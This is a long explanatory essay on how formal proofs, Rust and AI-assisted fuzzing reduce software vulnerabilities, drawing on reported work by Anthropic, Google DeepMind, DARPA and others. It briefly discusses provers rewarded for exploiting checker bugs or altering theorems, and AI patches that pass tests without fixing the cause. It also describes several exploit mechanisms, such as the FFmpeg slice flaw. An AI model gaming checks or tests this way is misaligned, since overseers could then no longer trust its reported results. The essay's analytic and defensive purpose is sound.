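Software with a machine-checked proof can still have bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which all came with such proofs. These systems keep data consistent across several computers even when messages go missing.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer. One of these allowed a client to insert an extra command into a request. Three more bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could make a tool report success after the program that did the proving had crashed. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had verified.

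This is good evidence that the proofs worked, but it should reassure an engineer who worries about accidents more than it reassures a defender. Accidents happen all over a program, so verifying nine tenths of the code may prevent most of them, but an attacker can spend all their time on the remaining tenth. Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs partly by identifying the assumptions behind each verified component and testing whether they held, and an attacker could sensibly start the same way.

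Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, uses data compression to show how short a specification can be: decompressing a compressed file must return the original. An AI proved that a compression program written in Lean does this. The specification is useful, but it covers only files that the program itself compressed. Whoever wrote it assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the file would not come from an attacker. An attacker would send a file that no compression program had produced, and a separate theorem has to cover what happens then.

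The second example is a bug that no specification of compression would cover. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes testing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, with huge numbers of generated inputs. The tests found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The runtime belongs to the trusted base, so the proof was still correct.

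### From fuzz tests to theorems

Until recently, proofs on this scale took more work than all but a few software developers could manage. The first seL4 proof took about twenty person-years, including work on general tools. Language models have sharply reduced the work required. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects a faulty proof and the model has to try again.

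Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, put this into practice in October 2026. They did so because, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences are no longer enough. The two companies started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, running it on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes and passes it to a library function.

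A fuzz test checks that a function handles each input tried without failing. Anthropic and Theorem automatically turned these tests into specifications that require the function to handle every input without failing. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, an established proof language. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. They establish that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error (reading or writing memory it shouldn't) or a failed assertion (a check the programmers put into the code).

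The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives the total length of the proofs. OpenNET's Russian-language account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. That is more than thirty lines of proof per instruction, and no company would pay people to write that much for an image decoder.

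The theorem covers far more inputs than testing can. A fuzzer that tries a million inputs a second gets through about 2⁴⁵ in a year, while the number of possible inputs just under 64 megabytes is roughly 2 to the power of half a billion. The theorem is also a worst-case guarantee. If an attacker can only send data to a program, any attack is a string of bytes, so if no string of bytes causes a crash, the attacker can't cause one, however clever they are.

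Proof attempts also failed where the code was wrong. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In these cases, trying to prove that the code met its specification uncovered vulnerabilities, and the specification required only a normal exit.

The guarantee covers only programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, in a modelled Linux environment. Most phones and PCs use other processors, so they run different machine code from the code Claude verified. An attacker might also reach functions that no fuzz test calls, or send a file larger than the proof covers. A program can also exit normally and still behave incorrectly. For example, a login library that accepted an empty password could pass every one of these tests. Anthropic and Theorem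 went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its file format.

Choosing the entry points required knowledge of attackers. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had already considered which functions handle data from untrusted sources, and put the tests there. Claude used their 239 choices of where an attack might begin and didn't need to know the reasons for them.

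### Signal, down to the machine code

Google DeepMind took on more ambitious properties the next month. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections of the Signal messaging app's protocol down to individual machine instructions. The protocol also protects WhatsApp and Google Messages. The work took four weeks.

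Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code* a system that strictly separates writing specifications from proving them. One agent, guided by people, wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean checked it against the specification that people had approved. This prevents a prover from making its job easier by changing the theorem. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and machine model.

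Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes DeepMind's account of the human review. Experts reviewed every specification, and the agents then went over the proof and picked out about one percent of the code for people to look at again. Clive Robinson, commenting on Schneier's blog, asked who was going to read six million lines, given that a paperback has about 10,000. Nobody has to, as long as Lean's checker works, and the trusted part is only two to three paperbacks long, which experts can read. The one-percent selection is a weaker safeguard than the checker because people relied on the agents to point out the right places.

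The specifications contain many assumptions about attackers. Forward secrecy means that somebody who steals the keys on a phone today can't read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again after such a theft, provided the thief doesn't interfere for a while. Nobody would think of either property without imagining a thief who gets into a phone for a limited time. Once someone has written either property in Lean, though, a prover works only with a statement about keys, messages and the order of events.

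Signal's designers also want protection against future quantum computers. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs in the style of the chosen-plaintext game cover only attackers with ordinary computers. For quantum attackers, the team proved that the handshake stays secret in a symbolic model, which, like Dolev and Yao's, assumes the cryptography never fails.

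The team also tested whether its specifications could catch real mistakes. It put two historical bugs back into test programs, and machine-checked proofs showed that each one violated a security theorem. This is better evidence than a failure to find a proof, because a prover can fail for many reasons. But the test covered only two bugs, both already known, so it remains uncertain how well the specifications would catch new kinds of mistakes.

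DeepMind verified a small command-line program that uses Signal's library for conversations between two people, but not the whole library or app. The proof also leaves out key generation, where a mistake can break the encryption. Between 2006 and 2008, a faulty change to the Debian version of Linux weakened its random numbers, so it could generate only about 32,000 different keys of a given type and size, few enough for an attacker to try them all. The proof doesn't cover malware that reads messages off the screen either.

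A security proof may also assume that the attacker cannot replace the keys that identify users. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) analysed a model of Signal with Verifpal, a tool for teaching protocol analysis. All of Signal's guarantees in that model fail if the attacker can replace users' identity keys before they reach the other side. Users can rule this out by comparing the "safety number" that Signal shows them, but no proof about the software can establish that they make the comparison.

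### Who decides what to prove?

This question matters more as proofs become easier to produce. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses how Boris Cherny, a developer at Anthropic, asked Claude to translate a piece of the company's software into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, think the bugs were real and the method valuable. But when an AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, a successful check shows only that the three are consistent with each other. The model may leave out the part of the program that an attacker would use.

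Sometimes other people have already done the hard part of a security proof, which is deciding what attacks the software must withstand. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for the cryptographic library used in Windows, beginning with the post-quantum scheme ML-KEM. Microsoft's engineers took the specification from the public standard, so neither they nor the prover needed a model of the attacker. The cryptographers who designed ML-KEM had already considered attackers when they chose which security game it should withstand. Most software has no such standard. For example, nobody has written down exactly what a hospital's booking system must never do.

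Finding proofs is therefore a good job for a restricted system, and the largest one by volume. A prover for Signal needs the approved theorem, the program and a description of the processor. It could do its work without knowing that people send messages or that anyone might want to read them. Today's provers, Claude and Gemini, are not restricted systems, so the results show only that finding proofs can be cleanly separated from the other work. Using a very capable prover, restricted or not, adds a further risk, because training that rewards accepted proofs also rewards exploiting any bug in the checker. Fonseca and colleagues found a tool that reported success after a crash, even though nobody was trying to make it do so, so the checker should get the most suspicious review of all.

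A restricted system could also help with the model of the machine. Rowhammer and speculative execution come from how the hardware works, and a system with detailed knowledge of chip design might find the next such effect before anyone exploited it. Recognising the effect as a security problem would require knowing that another program may be measuring how long operations take, which is capability knowledge.

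Choosing which properties to prove, unlike proving them, requires knowing what attackers do. Messaging apps are expected to recover after a thief has copied their keys because someone knew that police, border guards and jealous partners sometimes get hold of a phone for an hour and then give it back. A restricted system could prove that an app recovers, but the people who write the system's specifications would have to know that such thefts happen.

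## How much does removing a whole class of bugs achieve?

Somebody has to choose what to prove about a program, but a language designer can choose memory safety once for everyone who uses the language, because it is worth having in almost every program. A memory-safe program never reads or writes memory it should not. C and C++ don't guarantee this. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome to memory errors.

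### A nine-letter password

One of Wallach's examples is a C program that checks a password. It sets aside eight bytes of memory for the user's input and keeps a flag that changes from 0 to 1 if the password is right. The program copies the input into the eight bytes without checking its length. If the flag sits right after those bytes and the user types nine letters, the ninth overwrites the flag. The flag is then no longer 0, so the program prints "Welcome!" to someone who doesn't know the password.

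In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever is stored next to it. A long enough overflow can overwrite the address at which the program will resume after the current function, which may let an attacker take over the program. In a use-after-free error, a program releases a piece of memory but keeps using it after other data, perhaps the attacker's, has been stored there.

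For decades engineers mostly tried to make such errors harder to exploit. A stack canary, for example, is a secret number placed in front of the resume address. If an overflow has changed the number, the program stops. But the nine-letter password changes only the flag, so the canary doesn't stop it. These defences are designed against a known method of attack, so a different method can get around them.

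Rust, a language that competes with C on speed, prevents the errors themselves. Every list carries its length, and the program checks each position against that length before reading or writing there, unless the compiler can tell the check is unnecessary. Rust prevents use-after-free errors through ownership. Each piece of memory belongs to one variable, and the compiler adds code to free it when that variable goes out of scope. If ownership passes to another variable, the compiler rejects any later use of the first one.

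Other parts of the program can borrow the memory. Any number of them may read it at once, or a single one may change it, but none may keep it after its owner has gone. So a program can't add an item to a list while it is still using a reference to the first item. Adding the item might move the list to a larger piece of memory, and the reference would then point to the old one.

The Rust compiler checks ownership and borrowing before a program runs, without modelling an attacker. It applies the same rules to a card game as to a bank's payment system. The result is still a worst-case guarantee, because the rules hold for every input.

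Google's Gemini translated Wallach's program into Rust, and the new version stores the input in a string that grows to fit it. Both versions compare the input with a password written in the program itself. Rust allows this, even though anyone who can read the file can find the password.

### Android since 2019

The best evidence comes from Android, whose developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports a share below 20% for 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the drop in share wasn't just due to other bugs becoming more common.

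Vander Stoep also reports that Android's roughly five million lines of Rust had produced one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one bug is uncertain, but even if Google was lucky and the expected number was five or six, Rust's rate would still be about 900 times lower. People have also had less time to search the Rust code, which might explain a gap of a few times but hardly a gap of hundreds of times.

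The one bug was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images. It was in a block marked "unsafe", a keyword that lets programmers do things the compiler can't check, such as using raw memory addresses. About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If that code were as error-prone as C, Google would have expected about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the real number is so much lower, but suggests that unsafe blocks keep most of Rust's checks, are small enough to reason about and are reviewed more carefully. Google fixed the bug before release, and Android's memory allocator would have turned the overflow into a crash anyway.

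### Does old code get safer?

Google achieved this without rewriting Android, most of which was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Its explanation is that vulnerabilities have something like a half-life, because people gradually find and fix them. If they last λ years on average, the fraction remaining after t years is e^(−t/λ). With the 2.5-year average in Google's simulation, five-year-old code has e², or 7.4, times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lifetimes in a 2022 study of open-source software give a factor of 3.4. Most memory errors are therefore in recent code, and the total will fall if a team writes its new code in Rust, even if it doesn't rewrite the old code.

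This argument assumes that attackers search no better than earlier bug hunters did. The lifetimes come from bugs that people and their tools found, so they don't show how many bugs those searches missed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With an average lifetime of 2.5 years, only about one bug in 50,000 would survive that long. One old bug in a system other than Android doesn't refute the average, but the formula only describes how quickly past searches found bugs. Leaving old code alone is safe to the extent that the assumption about attackers holds, and that assumption is capability knowledge, which AI is making out of date.

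### Translating C into Rust

Old code therefore needs attention too, but rewriting it by hand is expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of a trillion dollars for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. He manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme is meant to automate the rewriting and match the standard of a skilled Rust developer. Six teams started in June 2025, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates their tools.

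An older program, C2Rust, converts C to Rust by fixed rules. It follows the original so closely that it keeps the raw memory addresses, and the memory errors can remain too. *C2RustXW* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the resulting functions are still unsafe. Language models can do better because they can reorganise a program's data to fit Rust's rules.

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes the tool that Intel built for the programme. Software splits the C code into small pieces, and a language model translates them one at a time. A line at the top of each Rust file makes the compiler reject unsafe blocks, and the model tries again until the code compiles. The tool translated a command-line program for the version-control system Git, about 112,000 lines of C, into Rust with no unsafe blocks. The translation cost about 55 cents for each of some 4,600 pieces, or roughly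 two cents a line.

The translated program was memory-safe, but it didn't work properly. One of its main commands crashed immediately because the translation compared the addresses of two pieces of data instead of their contents. The model had also left some file operations as empty placeholders, which still compile. Arvinte and Cornelius had withheld the existing tests to see how hard the result would be to repair. After eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of AI use, the official benchmark ran and the broken command gave exactly the right output. The tool did receive test results for 80 much smaller projects, and 75 of those translations passed all their tests.

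However, passing the available tests may not show that a translation is correct. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six interpreters, programs that run code written in another language. Their system, Reboot, removes features from the C program one at a time until little is left. It translates this minimal version, then restores the features in Rust, testing the program at each step. The translations cost between $460 and $1,780 each and passed every test the system had been given, but only 62% to 92% of the tests it had not been given. Wang and colleagues also put 20 old vulnerabilities back into one interpreter before translating it, and the memory errors among them were gone from the translation.

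Sim and Cho (2026), in *ENCRUST*, take the opposite approach to Intel, starting from working but unsafe Rust and removing unsafe constructs while checking that the program still runs correctly. They removed a large part of these constructs from 15 real programs, with nearly 200,000 lines in total, and every test still passed.

Wallach thinks showing that two programs are equivalent is harder than translating one into the other. Strict equivalence is also undesirable, since an exact copy of his password program would still admit anyone who typed nine letters. Arvinte and Cornelius therefore compare the two versions only on inputs for which the C language defines what should happen. Many old programs also have too few tests, so they asked Claude Mythos Preview to write new ones for 68 libraries. In the median library, these tests exercised 91% of the branches, the points where a program can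 go one way or another.

But tests can miss differences, and *Heimdall* (2026) notes that nearly all translators rely on tests or fuzzing to compare the original program with its translation. It instead requires a formal check that the two are equivalent, which is feasible partly because it handles only eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. In most other software, a translator might drop a permission check unnoticed. This would replace a memory error with a logic bug, where a program does something it shouldn't without crashing or corrupting memory.

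A restricted system could do all of this work. It needs the C code, the rules of both languages and a way to compare results, but no information about who might attack the program.

### A memory error in a memory-safe program

Some programs need unsafe operations even when they are written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use virtual machine monitors, which let several customers share one computer while keeping them apart, and these have to deal with hardware through raw memory addresses. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found a bug in one of these unsafe operations, in a monitor already in production use. The bug let a malicious customer write outside the monitor's permitted memory.

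That would make it easy to crash the host, but Mythos Preview could not turn the bug into a working takeover. *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), from Amazon's cloud company AWS, may describe the same bug, in a monitor called Firecracker that is written in Rust. AWS fixed the Firecracker bug on the day of the report and credited Anthropic with finding it. AWS says that running code on the host would require further conditions, and that the bug affected none of its own services.

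The bug doesn't undermine the Android results, since Rust's guarantee never covered unsafe blocks. But attackers can concentrate on those blocks, as they can on the unverified parts of a verified system. In a virtual machine monitor, the blocks lie on the boundary that a malicious customer most wants to cross. The `unsafe` keyword makes them easy to find, for reviewers as well as attackers. The guarantee also depends on the compiler, and *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have found a logic bug in the compiler too.

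Safe Rust also leaves some attacks open. Wallach points out that it doesn't stop Spectre, which works below the level of the language. A failed bounds check usually stops the program, so an attacker who can trigger one may no longer be able to steal data but can still take a service down. In November 2025, a Rust program at the internet company Cloudflare stopped because a value it expected was missing, causing an outage without any attacker being involved.

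### Where do the attackers go?

If one type of attack stops working, criminals may switch to another. British banks introduced chip cards in the mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2008, losses from lost and stolen cards roughly halved, while fraud losses on purchases by phone, post and internet roughly doubled. Online shopping was also growing, so switching explains only part of the increase.

Google's figures allow a rough check for something similar in Android. Dividing the number of memory errors by their share of all vulnerabilities gives the total, and subtracting the memory errors from that total gives the number of other vulnerabilities.

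| Android vulnerabilities | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 223 | 36 (Google's projection for the full year) |
| Memory errors as a share of the total | 76% | 24% |
| Implied total | about 293 | about 150 |
| Implied number of other vulnerabilities | about 70 | about 114 |

Other vulnerabilities rose by about 60%. But in Google's simulation, which uses numbers similar to Android's, the code doubles every six years. At that rate, Android's code would have grown by almost 80% over the same period, so other vulnerabilities would not have become more common per line.

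Such counts also depend on how hard people look. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the table implies for all of 2024. The two totals may count slightly different things, but Android's code surely hasn't become that much worse in two years. More importantly, the table counts reported bugs, not the ones attackers used, so it can't rule out a shift among attackers.

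The bugs that Claude models have found in open-source software give a better idea of what attackers could still exploit. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had published details of about 95 of them in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. About two thirds are memory errors, almost all of them in C and C++ programs such as LibreOffice and Wireshark. The share is that high partly because Carlini and colleagues favoured memory errors in their search, since an automatic tool can confirm them.

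Programs written in JavaScript, PHP, Ruby and Go have different bugs, which let attackers skip a login, slip their own commands into a database query or reach files they shouldn't. Some are just as serious as a buffer overflow. For example, a bug in gitoxide, a Rust version of Git, allowed a malicious project to run its own commands on the computer of someone who updated part of the project.

Google argues that memory errors tend to be more severe than other vulnerabilities, easier to reach remotely and useful for more kinds of attack. If so, removing them leaves attackers worse off on average, even if they all switch to other methods. This seems right for phones and operating systems but is less convincing for websites. Web developers have mostly used memory-safe languages for decades, and attackers have got in through logins and database queries.

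Engineers can remove some of these other classes in the same way. Cross-site scripting bugs let an attacker use a website to run code in another visitor's browser. Google removed this class by giving developers tools that make the mistake very hard to write. Predicting which remaining class a particular group of criminals will try next would still take knowledge of their behaviour.

The decision to begin with memory errors also depended on knowledge of attackers. Counting the bugs in a program requires no such knowledge, but Google also prioritised memory errors because attackers were more likely to exploit them, which people learn by investigating real attacks. Wallach uses similar evidence when he recommends first replacing parsers, the code that reads complicated files from outside. He cites a security company's count of 300,000 malicious documents among the files it had analysed. People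 could give a restricted system these priorities along with the code.

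## Can a machine find vulnerabilities without thinking about who would use them?

Nobody will translate all the world's old C code soon, so defenders still have to find its bugs, preferably before attackers do. The defenders' most productive automatic method began in 1988, when a thunderstorm garbled what Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, was typing to a Unix computer over a phone line. The garbled text kept crashing ordinary programs. Miller and his students then deliberately fed random characters to the standard Unix utilities, and between a quarter and a third crashed or hung. They called the method fuzzing. An attacker can send anything that a noisy phone line can, so these crashes were a security problem even though nobody had been thinking about attackers.

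### How a fuzzer searches

Purely random input rarely gets far. If an image reader rejects every file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes, a random file has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing that first check. Modern fuzzers therefore use coverage, a record of which parts of the program each input reaches:

1. An engineer supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds, such as small valid images.
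2. The fuzzer picks a seed and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit or deleting a few bytes.
3. It runs the program on the result and records which code runs.
4. If a bug oracle, an automatic test of whether a run went wrong, detects a failure, the fuzzer saves the input for the engineer.
5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds. Otherwise it throws the input away.
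6. The fuzzer goes back to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

Suppose the image reader compares the four bytes one at a time, and the fuzzer changes one of them to a random value on each run. When the first byte is right, the program reaches the code for the second comparison for the first time, so the fuzzer keeps that input and makes further changes to it. Each byte takes about a thousand runs, so all four take about four thousand instead of billions. In 2014 Michał Zalewski, who wrote the fuzzer AFL, ran it on a program that reads JPEG images, with a single starting file containing the word "hello". Within hours AFL had produced valid JPEGs.

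The simplest oracle is a crash. But a program can write past the end of a block of memory without crashing, so engineers usually add AddressSanitizer, a tool that puts forbidden zones around each block and stops the program if it reads or writes in one. This oracle works on any C program, and nobody has to specify what the program is for.

Once people have chosen the entry points, the loop needs no information about who might send an input or why. Google's OSS-Fuzz works this way. It launched in 2016, two years after Heartbleed, a memory error that let strangers read the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. By May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects.

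### A line that ran five million times

FFmpeg, a library that handles video in most browsers and phones, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in it. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw (reported in PiunikaWeb, 2026).

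The flaw is in the code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It reserves one number to mean "no slice". FFmpeg had no limit on the number of slices in a frame, so in a frame with an extremely large number of them, a real slice gets the reserved number. FFmpeg then treats an empty place in the table as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

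AddressSanitizer would have caught that write immediately, but the fuzzers never produced such a frame. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, and the program runs the same code for the two-hundredth slice as for the twentieth. AFL counts how often a piece of code runs, but it treats all counts of 128 or more alike. It therefore doesn't favour a frame with ten thousand slices over one with two hundred, and it has almost no chance of reaching the reserved number by luck.

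Someone who reads the code can spot the conflict without running anything, by noticing that the slice counter can reach a number that already means something else. This takes arithmetic and the knowledge that a file may contain anything at all, which is capability knowledge. It doesn't take a theory of who would make such a video. (Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical, because they think it would be hard to turn into a working attack.)

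### From the AI Cyber Challenge to Mythos

DARPA had already tried to combine the two kinds of search. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. At the final in August 2025, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real vulnerabilities, and the average task cost about $152. The winner, ATLANTIS, used language models alongside fuzzers. A system got credit for a discovery only if it produced an input that set off an oracle, so a persuasive bug report was not enough.

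Carlini and colleagues used a much simpler setup for Mythos Preview. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and, in one paragraph, essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test each guess, and wrote a report with an input that demonstrated the bug. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers ran many copies and pointed each at a different file. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

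The search began with the files the model had rated most promising on a scale from 1 to 5. A file rated 1 might only define some constants, while a file rated 5 might read raw data from the internet or check users' logins. This rating already contains a crude threat model, since it prioritises the places an outsider can reach.

The approach found many bugs that fuzzing had missed. Carlini and colleagues ran the model on about 7,000 entry points in projects that OSS-Fuzz covers. It caused 595 crashes of the two least severe grades and took complete control of the program's execution on ten fully patched targets. The search of OpenBSD that found the 27-year-old bug took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

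### Finding outruns fixing

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

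Anthropic has also searched open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. The table combines the company's May dashboard and progress report with its November dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

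Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 vulnerabilities a day and maintainers, who look after the projects, patched about three, so the backlog tripled. A serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies can patch flaws faster in their own code because they don't have to report them to someone outside the company and wait for a reply. According to Anthropic, users of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy.

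Having AI write all the patches wouldn't simply clear the backlog. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under a range of conditions. Both models rarely produced a complete fix without changing the program's other behaviour. They often closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Six deliberately hard cases don't tell us much about ordinary bugs, and both models already have stronger successors. But the Open Source Security Foundation's new guide for developers (OpenSSF, 2026) still recommends that a person review every AI-written patch. It also recommends looking for vulnerabilities in one step and confirming them in another, because an agent that does both at once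 often dismisses real ones.

### Can outsiders check the figures?

By June, maintainers had patched fewer than a hundred of the findings. That month, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

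VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, did a closer audit. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger of findings about five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 vulnerabilities as patched, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Another 247 entries were withdrawn or duplicates. Garrity also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, who received five findings from Mythos and judged one to be a real vulnerability.

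Anthropic's own measure looks far better. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% as valid. But more than 31,000 candidates had no such review, and 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers unchecked. Anthropic also counts a bug as valid even if somebody had already reported it, the faulty code is hard to reach, or the bug lies outside the project's threat model. A maintainer may reasonably call such a finding useless.

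There is good evidence that many of the bugs are real and serious. The FFmpeg developers thanked Anthropic for working patches. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, which is hard to reconcile with Schneier's view that the new model was no better than others. Perhaps the most convincing evidence is a recording of a Microsoft meeting in May that wasn't meant for the public. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes an engineer asking in the recording whether Mythos had lived up to the hype, and a manager saying yes. In April alone it had found 90 critical bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software. Schneier's suspicion about the patches also has an ordinary explanation, since people have to write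 and test them. His complaint about missing details holds up better, because outsiders still can't check most of the findings from the public totals.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is changing how fast people find vulnerabilities and which types they find. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). AI-found vulnerabilities are also more likely than others to allow remote code execution, where an attacker runs their own program on somebody else's machine (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). The headline of Antipov (2026), *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, puts the share of AI-found vulnerabilities that allow this at half. Some of the difference is probably due to what people direct the models to look for,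 since the memory errors that Carlini and colleagues favoured often allow this kind of attack.

### Bugs that don't crash

One bug that Anthropic has published, in the chat program Rocket.Chat, gave administrator rights to people who had never logged in. The program did for a stranger what it normally does for a real administrator, so there was no memory error for AddressSanitizer to detect. To see that anything was wrong, a bug finder has to know who is supposed to be an administrator.

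*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as memory safety, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". An engineer can build an oracle for the first kind once and reuse it for every program. The second kind, which logic bugs break, needs a new oracle for each program.

Sometimes an oracle is easy to build. An older version of Rust's text-search library, asked to find either "b" alone or any character followed by "abb", searched "zabb" and returned only the final "b" instead of the whole word. A general-purpose fuzzer had missed this because it couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) describes a remedy, which is to write a second version of the program, slow but simple, and compare the two answers. A small fuzzer by matklad found this bug and another, though matklad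 admits that knowing the answer in advance made the test easier. The remedy works for text search because mathematics determines the right answer, whereas anyone writing a simple second version of Rocket.Chat would have to decide who may do what.

In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using a language model on this problem. Pogorelec reports that the researchers took 21 known bugs from a database, an image library and two compression programs, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix. The model counted as having found a bug if it produced an input on which the old and fixed versions gave different results. Each method got three attempts per bug. In half of the trials, the researchers also told the model which rule the program was supposed to obey.

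| Method | Bugs found, rule withheld | Bugs found, rule supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The model reviews the code and runs experiments | 11 | 20 |
| The model tries to write an informal proof that the code is correct | 8 | 21 |
| The model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| The model guides symbolic execution, which solves for inputs that reach a chosen point | 0 | 2 (the model suspected 13) |

With only 21 bugs, the gap between 11 and 8 could easily be luck, unlike the gap between 11 and 0. Supplying the rule had an equally clear effect, taking the best methods from about half of the bugs to nearly all of them. The main thing the model had lacked was a statement of what the program should do. Newer models are also better at working this out themselves. Without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs by code review and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

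These bugs were public, so a model's training data might have included descriptions of some of them. That can't explain how the researchers found new bugs in macOS, in the part of Linux that checks eBPF programs, and in Caliptra, an open design for a security chip.

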